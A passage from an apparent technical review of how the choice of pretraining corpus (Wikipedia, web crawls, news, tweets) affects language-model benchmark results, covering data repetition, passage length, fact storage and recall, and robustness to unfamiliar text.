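The amount of text does not explain the results well either. On GLUE, the model pretrained on 1.4 gigabytes of product reviews scored 66.1, while the one pretrained on 27 megabytes of news scored 74.3. The model pretrained on forum answers scored highest, at 79.5, about the same as the released ELECTRA.

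Self-pretraining did less well at reading comprehension. On SQuAD, a RoBERTa model without pretraining had an F1 of 14.9. Pretraining on SQuAD's own 19 megabytes of text raised this to 67.2, and pretraining on Wikipedia and books raised it to 81.9. The outside corpus gave a score almost 15 points higher than self-pretraining on the task closest to the common claim about encyclopedic questions. Self-pretraining also depends on a large set of training examples, so it cannot explain how models such as GPT-3 perform tasks from an instruction alone. Krishna and colleagues acknowledge that this ability probably involves knowledge from the pretraining corpus.

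### Pretraining on text unrelated to the task

Pretraining can even help with tasks that have no domain in the usual sense. In *What do Large Language Models Learn beyond Language?*, Madasu and Srivastava (2022) fine-tuned models to recognize palindromes and anagrams, find the median of a list of numbers, and solve similar puzzles. They compared models without pretraining with models of the same design pretrained on very different kinds of text.

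A DeBERTa model (a later relative of BERT) without pretraining averaged 78% on six of the tasks when given 10,000 training examples. Pretraining on children's stories raised this to 85%, product reviews to 86%, and reviews with the words of each sentence shuffled to 90%. Even pretraining on random English words, drawn at frequencies typical of natural language, raised it to 87%. BERT models pretrained on Chinese text or computer code also did far better than BERT without pretraining. Only text of invented three-letter words failed to help.

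Children's stories don't cover medians, so the gain can't have come from their subject matter. But the experiment shows only that many corpora are each better than no pretraining, not that all corpora are equally good. With only 1,280 training examples, the DeBERTa model pretrained on reviews scored 50%, the model without pretraining scored 60%, and a multilingual version of DeBERTa scored 80%. The choice of corpus, or the amount of text in it, therefore mattered when labeled examples were scarce.

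Some of the published figures also look unreliable. The BERT results for Chinese text and for random English words are identical at all 15 training-set sizes, which suggests a copying error.

### How often a model rereads a small corpus

Wikipedia's small size complicates almost every comparison with web text. The T5 team's copy has about 4 billion tokens, so a training run of 34 billion tokens went through it about eight times, while a run of the same length on C4 didn't finish one pass. A run of 1.4 trillion tokens, the length of the longest BETR experiments, would go through Wikipedia about 350 times.

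To find out how much rereading matters, the T5 team cut C4 down to various sizes and kept the length of training the same.

| Tokens kept from C4 | Passes | GLUE | SuperGLUE | SQuAD (exact match) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | Under 1 | 83.28 | 71.36 | 80.88 |
| 537 million | 64 | 82.87 | 72.03 | 80.97 |
| 134 million | 256 | 82.62 | 69.97 | 79.78 |
| 34 million | 1,024 | 79.55 | 64.76 | 76.27 |
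| 8 million | 4,096 | 76.34 | 59.29 | 70.92 |

Sixty-four passes over the same text did little harm, but 1,024 did a lot. This weakens the skeptics' argument in one important case. The T5 model scored 3.4 points lower on SuperGLUE when it was pretrained on Wikipedia instead of C4. Its eight passes over Wikipedia are far too few to explain the loss, so the more likely cause is what Wikipedia contains or lacks.

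Models that predict the next word seem to tolerate less repetition. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained about 400 of them on parts of C4. A model with 8.7 billion parameters that read 44 billion tokens four times ended with a prediction error only 0.5% higher than one that read 178 billion different tokens once. Further passes were worth less and less. The researchers summarized the decline by estimating how many fresh tokens a repeated corpus is worth:

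D′ = U + 15U × (1 − e^(−(P − 1)/15))

Here U is the number of distinct tokens, P is the number of passes, and the value 15 comes from fitting the formula to their results. The second term cannot exceed 15U, so Wikipedia's 4 billion tokens can never be worth more than 64 billion fresh ones, however long training lasts. The table applies the formula to four lengths of training.

| Length of training run | Passes through Wikipedia | Equivalent fresh tokens |
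|---|---|---|
| 34 billion tokens (T5 comparison) | 8.5 | 28 billion |
| 140 billion (BETR, pages selected for one test) | 35 | 58 billion |
| 1.4 trillion (BETR, longest runs) | 350 | 64 billion |
| 15 trillion (Llama 3.1) | 3,750 | 64 billion |

The two longest runs would waste more than 95% of their computation. The actual results would probably be worse, because the formula doesn't account for any harm from extra passes. In some of Muennighoff and colleagues' runs with 44 passes, prediction error began to rise partway through training.

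Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured the decline more directly, by finding how much fresh text would give a model the same prediction error. A second pass was worth 87% to 102% as much as fresh text. They also found the number of passes at which repeated tokens are worth, on average, half as much as fresh ones:

P = 2.7 × (D/N)^0.24

D is the total number of training tokens, including repeats, and N is the number of parameters. A model with 7 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens has 200 tokens per parameter, which gives slightly under 10 passes. This is an extrapolation, because the study's main models had at most 361 million parameters. When models of different sizes were trained on the same billion tokens, the best number of passes fell from about 15 at 127 million parameters to 4 at 2 billion. Repeating a corpus of fixed size, such as Wikipedia,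 therefore stops helping a large model after fewer passes than a small one.

The limit on useful passes through the training text varies from corpus to corpus. *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* (2025) suggests that this limit rises with the amount of distinct text. *Train Smarter, Not Longer* (2026) contrasts the common rule of four passes with Microsoft's Phi-4, whose developers reported gains from up to 12 passes through text written by other models.

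The damage from repeating text also depends on how developers train the model. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a 257-million-parameter model repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens. They varied the weight decay, a setting that pulls the parameters toward zero to discourage memorizing. Prediction error fell from 3.88 with the usual weight decay to 3.42 with much stronger weight decay and other settings tuned to match. This lowered perplexity on the same text from about 48 to 31. Also training the model on inputs with some words hidden improved it further, by as much as having about 1.3 times as much distinct text would.

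This probably helps explain why the T5 models coped so well with 64 passes. Their training hides different words each time, so a repeated page becomes a new exercise. Chai and Xiong's formula for the cost of repetition, in bits per byte, gives a sense of the difference:

Cost = 0.0203 × ((P − 1)N/U)^1.07

For a next-word model the size of the T5 model, eight passes through Wikipedia would raise loss by a negligible amount, about 0.008 bits per byte. Sixty-four passes through 537 million tokens would raise it severely, by about 0.66, yet the T5 model's scores hardly changed with that much repetition. A small corpus can therefore look much worse under one training method than under another.

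### Passage length and the training exercise

Corpora also differ in how they divide text into training examples. In *Cloze-driven Pretraining of Self-attention Networks*, Baevski, Edunov and colleagues (2019) pretrained the same model separately on web text, news, and Wikipedia combined with books, then tested each version on GLUE. The table includes three of the GLUE tasks. In MRPC, the model judges whether two newswire sentences have the same meaning, and in RTE, whether one sentence follows from another. In QNLI, which is built from SQuAD, it judges whether a Wikipedia sentence contains the answer to a question.

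| Pretraining corpus | Tokens | MRPC | RTE | QNLI | GLUE average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 0.56 billion | 88.2 | 63.3 | 85.7 | 79.9 |
| Common Crawl | 4.5 billion | 87.3 | 65.7 | 86.2 | 80.8 |
| Common Crawl | 18 billion | 88.0 | 68.4 | 86.3 | 81.3 |
| News | 4.5 billion | 83.8 | 54.2 | 83.6 | 77.3 |
| Wikipedia and books | 3.3 billion | 86.4 | 63.8 | 86.9 | 79.7 |
| Wikipedia and books, in 512-token blocks | 3.3 billion | 86.4 | 60.4 | 86.2 | 78.9 |

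News text did worse than web text even on newswire sentences, which looks like strong evidence against domain match. But the news corpus consisted of single sentences, averaging 23 words, while the web examples were paragraphs averaging 50. A model that only ever sees one sentence at a time has little chance to learn how sentences relate. Baevski and colleagues blame this for a gap of 14 points on RTE. (Their figures give 11.5 points for equal amounts of text and 14.2 against the largest web corpus.)

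Other results support their explanation. With equal amounts of text, the model trained on news did slightly better than the one trained on web text at judging the sentiment of single sentences from film reviews (93.6 against 93.0). In the T5 experiments, a model trained on complete news pages scored higher on GLUE than one trained on C4. The poor result on newswire therefore reflects sentence length more than news content.

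Pretraining on Wikipedia and books gave the best QNLI score in the table, as expected if domain match helps, but it led the largest web corpus by only 0.6 points. Cutting the same text into 512-token blocks removed that lead and lowered the GLUE average by 0.8 points, not much less than the 1.1-point gap between Wikipedia with books and 4.5 billion tokens of web text.

The table also shows that adding more text has limited benefit. Using 32 times as much web text raised the average by 1.4 points. The model trained on the smallest web corpus averaged 2.6 points higher than the one trained on the news corpus, which had eight times as much text.

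ANNA, a model designed for question answering, allows a similar comparison on SQuAD. In *ANNA*, Jun, Jang and colleagues (2022) began with Wikipedia and added C4, Books3 (a large collection of books), or OpenWebText2 (an extended collection of pages linked from Reddit).

| Pretraining corpus | Size after cleaning | Exact match | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 12 GB | 85.51 | 90.99 |
| Wikipedia and C4 | 592 GB | 85.90 | 91.02 |
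| Wikipedia and Books3 | 63 GB | 85.40 | 90.79 |
| Wikipedia and OpenWebText2 | 34 GB | 84.79 | 90.27 |
| All four | 665 GB | 85.14 | 90.22 |

Adding nearly fifty times as much web text raised exact match by only 0.4 points, and adding everything lowered it slightly. The corpora differed by 1.1 points at most. Changes in method often made a larger difference:

- Hiding whole noun phrases instead of random pieces of words raised exact match from 83.7 to 86.3.
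- Cutting long documents into overlapping chunks gave 85.0, and cutting them without overlap gave 86.3.
- Replacing a standard vocabulary of word pieces with one that keeps many phrases whole raised the score from 85.3 to 86.3.

The experiment shows that a one-point lead on SQuAD is weak evidence about domain if anything besides domain has changed. It doesn't test how well web text would work in place of Wikipedia, because all of these models had Wikipedia in their training data.

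The T5 team's tests of training exercises support the skeptics' argument only in part. A model that learned by putting shuffled words back in order scored 67.6 on SQuAD, one that learned by continuing a text scored 78.0, and one trained roughly like BERT scored 80.7. That 13-point range is far wider than the 3.3 points between the best and worst of the six corpora. But four versions of the hidden-word exercise differed by only 0.8 points. Method can matter more than corpus when the methods are very different, as BERT's and GPT-2's are, but two sensible versions of the same method may differ less than two corpora do.

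### Encyclopedia articles inside web crawls

In comparisons of web text with Wikipedia, the web text usually includes Wikipedia articles. Wikipedia is one of the largest sources in the web corpus C4, and other websites reproduce its articles. Dodge and colleagues searched C4 for test examples from the GLUE benchmark and found exact matches for 53.6% of the QNLI sentences, which come from Wikipedia, but for only 1.8% of the questions. A model pretrained on C4 may therefore have been trained on many of the encyclopedia passages used to test it, but on few of the questions about them.

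Baevski and colleagues deliberately included 20 copies of English Wikipedia in their web corpus, which made up about 14% of the text. It is hardly surprising, then, that on QNLI the model trained on this corpus scored within a point of the one trained on Wikipedia and books.

Overlap between the web and encyclopedia corpora probably hides part of any real effect of domain. T5 gained only 0.4 points on SQuAD from pretraining on Wikipedia instead of C4, which may underestimate that effect. Even WebText, which excludes Wikipedia's own pages, may contain copies of Wikipedia articles from other sites.

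Repeated documents can also waste computation during training. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) reports on models trained on corpora in which repeated documents supplied a tenth of the tokens. A moderately sized group of documents repeated many times did more harm than a tiny group repeated many times or a large group repeated a few times. At the largest scale tested, the worst case wasted about a third of the computation. A model trained on a crawl full of copied articles could therefore do worse than one trained on a clean encyclopedia because of the copying rather than the domain.

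### What a fair comparison needs

A convincing test of web text against encyclopedia text would need several controls, and none of the main experiments has all of them.

1. **Equal amounts of distinct text and equal numbers of passes.** The French comparison of 4-gigabyte samples has this control. Krishna and colleagues matched the amount of text in their Wikipedia samples. The T5 comparison had equal training lengths but very unequal corpora.
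2. **The same model and training exercise, with settings that suit each corpus.** The T5 and French teams kept the model and exercise fixed. But settings chosen for fresh web text can put a small, repeated corpus at a disadvantage, as the results on weight decay show.
3. **Examples of similar length.** Baevski and colleagues' news corpus fails this test, although they did try cutting Wikipedia and books in two ways.
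4. **No encyclopedia articles in the web text, and no test passages in either corpus.** C4 fails on both counts. The BETR team removed text that overlapped with test questions, but they were comparing web pages with other web pages.
5. **Several pretraining runs per corpus.** Kim and colleagues ran each of their selections from DCLM-Baseline three times. The T5 team repeated only the C4 run, and the French team repeated none.
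6. **Tests of both encyclopedic and casual writing, with and without fine-tuning.** The T5 comparison had SQuAD but no tweets, and the experiments with BERTweet had tweets but no encyclopedic questions. Krishna and colleagues tested both kinds of writing, but only after fine-tuning.

Krishna and colleagues' comparison with equal-sized samples of Wikipedia comes closest to testing the claim about casual writing, but their model had only 14 million parameters and was trained on at most 1.4 gigabytes of text. They did not run this comparison on SQuAD, so the claim about encyclopedic questions still lacks a size-matched test.

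## Whether encyclopedic question answering rewards stored facts or familiar writing

Even if a size-matched test showed that Wikipedia text helps with encyclopedic questions, it wouldn't show why. The text might help because it contains the facts or because it gives a model practice with encyclopedic style. If the facts matter, a developer could train on any text that states them, including forum threads. If the style matters, the text would have to read like an encyclopedia but could cover other subjects.

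### One question asked two ways

*Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2022) gives the example question "In what city was the poet Dante born?" To answer it in a closed-book test, a model must have stored the link between Dante and Florence. In a reading comprehension test, it only has to find "Florence" in a passage.

The choice of corpus should therefore affect closed-book question answering and reading comprehension differently. If a developer deleted every mention of Dante from the pretraining text, the model would probably fail the closed-book question but could still copy "Florence" from the passage. If the developer instead rewrote every encyclopedia article as a chatty forum post with the facts intact, the model should still answer the closed-book question. Any drop in performance would be in reading comprehension, because the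 passage's style would be unfamiliar.

Kandpal and colleagues tested the GPT-Neo family of models on Natural Questions with and without a supporting passage. Without a passage, the models did much better on facts that many pretraining documents mentioned. When given about 300 words from the right Wikipedia article, they did better on rarely mentioned facts instead. Human annotators also did better on these facts, perhaps because questions about obscure subjects tend to be simple and the articles short.

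A language model can be much better at answering encyclopedic questions with the relevant documents in front of it than from memory. In *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*, Lin, Berges and colleagues (2025) used 3,449 questions that Wikipedia answers from SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters answered 7.4% of them from memory and 65.9% with the documents. Its pretraining text almost certainly included the Wikipedia articles. The model could read encyclopedic prose fairly well, so it lacked either the facts or a way to recall them.

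SQuAD gives the model a passage to read with every question, so the 0.4 points that T5 gained on it with Wikipedia in the pretraining text are very weak evidence about stored facts. The small gain suggests that a web crawl already contains nearly enough expository prose for a model to learn to read encyclopedia text.

### T5 without passages

Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters*, fine-tuned T5 to answer questions without a passage to read. The table shows exact-match scores for versions pretrained only on unlabeled text. For comparison, the last row gives the best result they list for a system that looks up documents before answering.

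| Model | Natural Questions | WebQuestions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5, 220 million parameters | 25.7 | 28.2 | 24.2 |
| T5, 770 million | 27.3 | 29.5 | 28.5 |
| T5, about 3 billion | 29.5 | 32.4 | 36.0 |
| T5, about 11 billion | 32.8 | 35.6 | 42.9 |
| T5, about 11 billion, with extra practice on names and dates | 35.2 | 42.8 | 51.9 |
| System with document lookup | 41.5 | 42.4 | 57.9 |

These scores are probably too low. When Roberts and colleagues checked 150 answers marked wrong on Natural Questions, only 62% were really wrong. The rest used different wording from the reference, gave a correct answer that the annotators had missed, or responded to a question with no definite answer.

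A model trained on web text could answer over 40% of quiz questions from memory. The answers to Natural Questions and TriviaQA come from Wikipedia, so the researchers expected more Wikipedia text to help. They first continued T5's pretraining on English Wikipedia with the same training task as before, but this had almost no effect. They suggest that T5 had already learned from the many Wikipedia articles in C4.

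They also pretrained T5 from scratch on Wikipedia alone, for up to 1 trillion tokens, or roughly 250 passes. Fine-tuned scores were "dramatically worse", however long the pretraining lasted, which they attribute to overfitting on a small corpus. T5's small gain on SQuAD came from a much shorter training run, so the two results aren't directly comparable, but pretraining on Wikipedia alone seems to prepare a model much better for answering questions about articles it can read than for answering from memory.

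A different training task, salient span masking, did help. Guu and colleagues had introduced it earlier that year. T5's usual task hides random stretches of text. In "Dante was born in Florence", it might hide "was born", which a model can restore from grammar alone. Salient span masking takes Wikipedia sentences that contain names or dates and hides one of those, so the model would have to supply "Dante" or "Florence". After 100,000 steps of this training, the largest model's TriviaQA score rose from 42.9 to 51.9.

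Roberts and colleagues also trained the model on the same sentences, which are unusually rich in facts, but masked words at random as usual. They saw no significant improvement, so the gain depended on which words were hidden. This is strong evidence that adding Wikipedia text is not enough by itself. But they report no run that hid names and dates in ordinary web pages, so Wikipedia may still be an especially good source for this kind of training. Quiz answers are also mostly names and dates, so some of the gain may come from practice at producing them rather than from newly stored facts.

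### How often pretraining text mentions a fact

If closed-book tests reward stored facts, scores should depend on how often each fact appears in the corpus. Kandpal and colleagues estimated this frequency by running a program that recognizes people, places and things over 2.1 terabytes of pretraining text. They counted a document as relevant to a question if it mentioned both the question's subject and its answer, such as Dante and Florence. The count is rough, since in a check of 300 TriviaQA questions, only a third of the sampled documents contained enough to answer the question and another 27% contained some useful information.

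Accuracy still rose steeply with the number of relevant documents. The largest BLOOM model, with 176 billion parameters, correctly answered about 25% of TriviaQA questions with around 10 relevant documents and over 55% of those with around 10,000.

Questions about rare facts might just be harder, so the researchers also ran a causal test. They picked 100 TriviaQA questions from each band of document counts (1 to 10, 10 to 100 and so on) and deleted all the relevant documents from C4, about 30% of the corpus. They then trained one model with 4.8 billion parameters on the full corpus and another on what remained. The second model did much worse on questions that originally had many relevant documents, and both models did badly on questions that had few. The second model also trained for 30% fewer steps, which made it slightly weaker overall, but this probably can't explain such a large drop.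 The deletion presumably changed which facts C4 contained far more than it changed the writing style, so the result favors stored facts over familiar writing.

It also matters how far corpora differ in the facts they repeat. Kandpal and colleagues ranked TriviaQA questions by their number of relevant documents in each of five corpora. The rankings for C4 and Wikipedia had a correlation of 0.90, where 1 would mean the same order. Well-known facts are well known in both, and swapping one corpus for the other changes their order of frequency rather little. (The researchers left out questions with no relevant documents, so the figure may hide facts that only one corpus contains.)

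*LMEnt* (2025) tracked mentions of people and things more precisely during pretraining and found that frequency alone did not determine which facts a model learned or forgot. When a fact first appears in training may also matter, as may the form of the person's or thing's name. Timing could matter because stored facts fade. *Facts in Stats* (2025) describes earlier experiments in which models learned fictional facts through many small updates, whose effects decayed unless the training text repeated the fact.

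### The need for varied wording

To study fact storage, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented 100,000 people so that no model could have learned about them elsewhere. They gave each person a six-sentence biography covering birth date, birth city, university, field of study, employer and place of work. They then pretrained a 124-million-parameter model on the biographies, fine-tuned it on questions about half the people, and asked it about the other half.

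When trained on one biography per person, the model could complete the biographies almost perfectly but answered only 9.7% of the questions. When trained on five versions of each biography, with different wording and sentence order, it answered 96.6%. Repetition did not replace this variety, as a model with 682 million parameters still failed to answer the questions after 1,350 passes through the single biographies.

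To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained simple classifiers to read each attribute from the model's internal activity partway through a biography. When the model had trained on only one version of each biography, a classifier could identify the employer only about 2% of the time until just before the text named it. The model had apparently learned to predict the employer from the earlier sentences, which a question that gives only a name doesn't include. When the model had trained on five reordered versions, the classifiers could identify nearly every attribute as soon as the person's name had appeared.

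When pretraining included questions about half the people, the model correctly answered 86.6% of questions about the rest, even with only one biography per person. Web crawls contain many pages of questions and answers, while Wikipedia has hardly any. Including several biographies for some people also raised accuracy on others who had only one. Varied web pages about celebrities may help a model use facts about obscure people, even when those facts appear only in an encyclopedia.

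This could explain more specifically why T5 pretrained on Wikipedia alone failed. Encyclopedia editors try to avoid saying the same thing twice, so 250 training passes over the text mostly repeat the same wordings. The explanation is plausible but unproven, because Wikipedia is much less uniform than the invented biographies and T5 was trained with a different objective.

Lin and colleagues found a similar pattern with real articles. They trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama model on several forms of the Wikipedia articles behind their 3,449 questions. Each set of generated text came to about 4 billion words.

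| Further training | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| None | 7.4% |
| The articles, repeated | 15.9% |
| Paraphrases of the articles | 25.7% |
| Questions and answers about the articles | 47.9% |
| Active Reading | 66.3% |
| None, but with the articles supplied at test time | 65.9% |

In Active Reading, a model proposes ways to study an article, such as arranging its events on a timeline, and then uses each one to write new text. The best version also told the model what kind of test to expect, but a version without that hint still reached 63.3%. The Active Reading text was more varied than the question-and-answer text, but in a sample of 100 questions it contained the answer slightly less often, so coverage of the answers does not explain its advantage.

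Scores ranged from 15.9% to 66.3%, even though the source was the same throughout. Wikipedia can improve closed-book answers, as long as training presents its facts in enough different ways.

Lin and colleagues then applied the method to 6 million Wikipedia articles and trained a model, WikiExpert, on the result mixed with an equal amount of ordinary pretraining text. Its score on all of SimpleQA rose from 7.3 to 23.5, compared with 17.1 for a Llama model with 405 billion parameters. The gains on more familiar facts were much smaller, from 29.0 to 31.2 on Natural Questions and from 64.3 to 68.5 on TriviaQA. This pattern is consistent with the model having already learned most common facts from ordinary web text.

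### Facts from a small part of a mixture

Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) report in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* that Wikipedia supplies less than 0.1% of the training tokens of OLMo 2, a recent family of open models. Whether a model can learn facts from such a small share depends partly on the text around them.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) measured stored knowledge in bits in a later part of *Physics of Language Models*. Their models stored about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit when it appeared 100 times. They estimated that a model with 7 billion parameters could hold all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks combined, so limited capacity is not an obvious reason for a model of that size to fail at encyclopedic questions.

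They then filled seven-eighths of the training text with junk: biographies of so many other people that the model could not learn them. The useful biographies still appeared 100 times each, but the model stored only a twentieth as much of their content as it did without the junk. When each useful biography began with a special marker, the model stored half as much as it did without the junk. The researchers compare this marker to writing "wikipedia.org" at the top of every Wikipedia article. The model was not told which text was reliable, but it could learn that text after the marker was worth storing.

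Here the source matters because it labels the text, rather than because of its writing style. The 20-fold loss is probably close to a worst case, because real web pages repeat many of the same facts as Wikipedia. When the junk consisted of a few biographies repeated many times, it did no harm.

Gu and colleagues instead mixed invented biographies into real web text from FineWeb-Edu. A model with 410 million parameters memorized almost none of the biographical facts when biographies made up 30% of the text, but about 80% of them when the share was 40%. Below the threshold, more training barely helped. With 20% biographies, a model with 70 million parameters still recalled almost nothing after training on each one about 3,000 times.

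Their explanation is that a small model has to spend its limited capacity where it reduces average prediction error the most. Learning a general pattern of web text pays off on many pages, while learning one person's birthday pays off only when that person appears. This implies a minimum frequency for a fact to be worth storing:

f ∝ 1 / M^(α + 1)

Here f is the minimum frequency, M is the size of the model, and α describes how quickly prediction error on web text falls as models grow. In the experiments, the whole exponent was about 1.15, so a model ten times larger could learn facts that were roughly 14 times rarer.

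A small model may therefore gain almost no rare facts from a little Wikipedia text, while a large one gains many. Gu and colleagues expect a less sudden threshold for Wikipedia as a whole, since its facts vary in difficulty. They supplemented real Wikipedia biographies with short lines that gave only a name, birth date and occupation. When these lines amounted to 30% of the length of the original biographies, the model learned about 20 times as many facts without an increase in the biographies' share of the mixture.

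General text can sometimes help recall. Lin and colleagues started from a pretrained model with 8 billion parameters and kept the number of training steps on their target articles fixed. The model lost recall when they trained it on a larger set of Wikipedia articles, and adding more general pretraining text restored it, though they don't know why.

### Further training on Wikipedia

Most current models have already learned from Wikipedia, and further training on it can lower their question-answering scores. In *CitePretrain*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) further trained a Llama 3 model of about 1 billion parameters on 418 million tokens of Wikipedia text. After fine-tuning, the model scored 31.3 on TriviaQA, compared with 34.7 without the extra Wikipedia training. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from two articles, it scored 25.3 instead of 26.0.

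Huang and colleagues conclude that the model had already memorized much of Wikipedia, so extra training on it had little to add. This agrees with what Roberts and colleagues found for T5. Memorization explains the lack of a gain better than the drop of 3.4 points, which may come from forgetting, chance, or the article titles that the researchers added to the text to teach the model to cite its sources. Even without the extra training, the model could name a correct source article for 59.6% of its TriviaQA answers, far more than the share it answered correctly, so it often named a correct source for a question it got wrong.

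Larger models did gain from further training on a mixed corpus of Wikipedia articles, web pages and research papers. On ASQA, a set of questions that call for long answers from Wikipedia, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's score rose from 25.4 to 28.6, and a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model's rose from 26.4 to 30.0. The corpus contained the articles that answer the questions, so these gains show the effect of carefully targeted articles, not of Wikipedia in general.

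Another of their experiments helps separate style from facts. They trained a model further on invented documents alone, then measured how well it predicted Wikipedia text and how well it answered TriviaQA questions after fine-tuning. Perplexity on Wikipedia rose from 6.7 to 32.2, while TriviaQA accuracy fell only from 56.0 to 50.8. When each invented document had a number attached, perplexity rose to 60.2 and accuracy was still 49.2. The model retained most of the facts even when it had become much worse at predicting encyclopedia text.

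A model can also predict a text well but recall few of its facts. In *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026), a 1-billion-parameter Llama model was trained 100 times on a set of documents about particular people and places. Its perplexity fell steadily and then leveled off, but its recall of facts peaked after three to five passes and then collapsed. How well a model predicts a kind of text is therefore a poor guide to how many of its facts the model can recall.

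A model that fails to recall a fact has not necessarily lost it. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) taught a model 20 facts one after another. When the model could no longer answer questions about a fact, the original statement still typically kept 69% of the log-probability it had gained from the teaching. For facts on which the model failed every question, over two thirds of the wrong answers contained material from a fact taught later. Closed-book scores measure what a model can retrieve, which may be considerably less than what it has stored.

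### Tasks drawn from online writing

The distinction between stored facts and familiar writing also applies to tweet classification. The task supplies the tweet, much as SQuAD supplies its passage, so stored facts about the world should matter less than familiarity with slang, spelling and tone. BERTweet's advantage on irony and sentiment fits this. But some of that familiarity is itself stored knowledge. To recognize "this album is mid" as a complaint, a model must have learned that "mid" means mediocre, and it could learn this from an online dictionary as well as from tweets. The tweet experiments did not include counts of how often each expression appeared in pretraining, so they can't separate knowledge of what expressions mean from familiarity with how tweets are written.

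HellaSwag mainly requires knowledge of everyday procedures, such as what people usually do after cracking eggs into a bowl. Few pages state this knowledge as a fact with a name or date. How-to articles convey it through the order of their steps, so content and format are hard to separate. This may be why HellaSwag scores depended more on the mix of formats than on the mix of topics in Wettig and colleagues' experiments, and why the pages that BETR selected for TriviaQA helped so little on HellaSwag.

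Where a test's questions come from does not settle which ability it measures. ELI5's questions come from a Reddit forum, but Huang and colleagues scored answers by whether they contained the claims in a reference answer, which mostly rewards knowledge. Further training on the mixed corpus raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's ELI5 score from 11.5 to 14.5, and adding generated questions and answers raised it to 17.6. Closed-book tests on Natural Questions also mostly reward knowledge.

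### An experiment to separate facts from style

A direct test would vary facts and style independently. Researchers could invent two sets of facts, A and B, and write each set both as encyclopedia articles and as forum threads, making four collections. They would then train four models on the same web text, with Wikipedia and its copies removed, and add a different collection to each model's training data. Every fact would appear equally often and in the same number of wordings.

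For reading comprehension, the passages would cover a third set of invented facts, C, so that no model could answer from memory. If closed-book tests reward stored facts and reading comprehension rewards familiar writing, the results should look like this:

| Text added to pretraining | Closed-book questions about A | Encyclopedia passages about C | Forum passages about C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, as encyclopedia articles | High | Higher | Lower |
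| A, as forum threads | High | Lower | Higher |
| B, as encyclopedia articles | Near zero | Higher | Lower |
| B, as forum threads | Near zero | Lower | Higher |

The researchers would need to repeat the experiment at several model sizes, because a small model might store nothing from either style. They could test casual writing in the same way by adding tweets that contain invented slang. The most informative comparison would be between the two models that learned about A. If the model trained on encyclopedia articles recalled more, encyclopedic prose itself would make facts easier to store, and Wikipedia would have an advantage over a web crawl that repeated the same facts equally often.

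## Whether the choice of corpus decides performance on unfamiliar text

The tests described so far mostly use kinds of text that a developer could have planned for, but people also use models on text that nobody anticipated. If performance depends on domain match, a model should do badly on any kind of text missing from its corpus. If models learn something more general from varied text, one trained on a broad crawl should do fairly well even on kinds of text the crawl lacks.

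### Unfamiliar to which training text

Text unlike a model's fine-tuning data may still be familiar from pretraining. Wikipedia contains nothing like nurses' handover notes, for example, but a large web crawl may well include nursing forums and course materials with sample notes.

A broad web crawl includes almost all kinds of ordinary public writing. Even C4, which comes from a single month's snapshot, includes news, patents, reviews, recipes and encyclopedia articles. The text it lacks is mostly private, written after the crawl, or removed by filters, such as computer code. Therefore, at least for models pretrained on the web, most tests that researchers call out-of-domain are outside the domain of the fine-tuning text but not of the pretraining text.

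### SQuAD models on new passages

Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020) ran the best-known test of this kind in *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*. They repeated the procedure behind SQuAD, with the same instructions and interface for the online workers, on passages from four sources: Wikipedia articles that SQuAD had not used, *New York Times* articles, Reddit posts, and Amazon reviews of home and kitchen products. They tested more than 100 models from the SQuAD leaderboard on the new questions. Members of the team also answered about 1,000 questions from each set to check whether the new questions were simply harder.

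| Source of passages | Average drop for models (F1) | Drop for humans (F1) | Slope of the fitted line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, new articles | 1.5 | 2.7 | 0.92 |
| *New York Times* | 3.8 | 0.1 | 1.02 |
| Reddit | 14.0 | 2.9 | 1.19 |
| Amazon reviews | 17.4 | 3.0 | 1.36 |

The models' scores fell far more than the humans' did on Reddit and Amazon, so harder questions can't explain most of the drop. Miller and colleagues also checked whether the new sets differed in answer types or sentence structure, or required more reasoning. None of these factors explained more than a small part of the drop.

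SQuAD scores predicted the new scores very well, in a nearly straight-line relationship with an R² between 0.89 and 0.99 (1 would be a perfect fit). Each extra point on SQuAD went with about 1.36 extra points on Amazon reviews (the slope of the line), so better models lost fewer points between the two.

All of these models had learned the task from Wikipedia passages, so the drops show the effect of leaving the fine-tuning domain. They don't clearly show any benefit from web pretraining. BERT had seen only Wikipedia and books, while most of XLNet's pretraining text came from the web. The large BERT baseline scored 92.7 on SQuAD and 80.8 on Amazon. Applying the slope from that point, we would expect the two best XLNet entries to score about 84 on Amazon, and they scored 85.7 and 81.7. This comparison is weak evidence because XLNet also differs from BERT in its design and training method.

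More varied fine-tuning text helped some models. The team tested competition models trained on six question-answering datasets, including SQuAD. The best one beat every SQuAD-only model on Reddit and Amazon text, but many of the others did no better than their SQuAD scores predicted.

### Effective robustness

A model that scores higher on SQuAD will usually score higher on Reddit passages too, so a high Reddit score alone doesn't show that the model copes unusually well with change. Researchers therefore measure how far a model lies above the line. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) applied this measure, called effective robustness, to a large collection of image models. It can be written as:

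ρ = y − β(x)

Here x is the model's score on the familiar test, y is its score on the unfamiliar one, and β(x) is the score the line predicts from x. Suppose models that score 90 on SQuAD usually score 75 on Amazon reviews. A model that scores 90 on SQuAD and 80 on the reviews has an effective robustness of 5 points, but one that scores 94 and 80 may have none.

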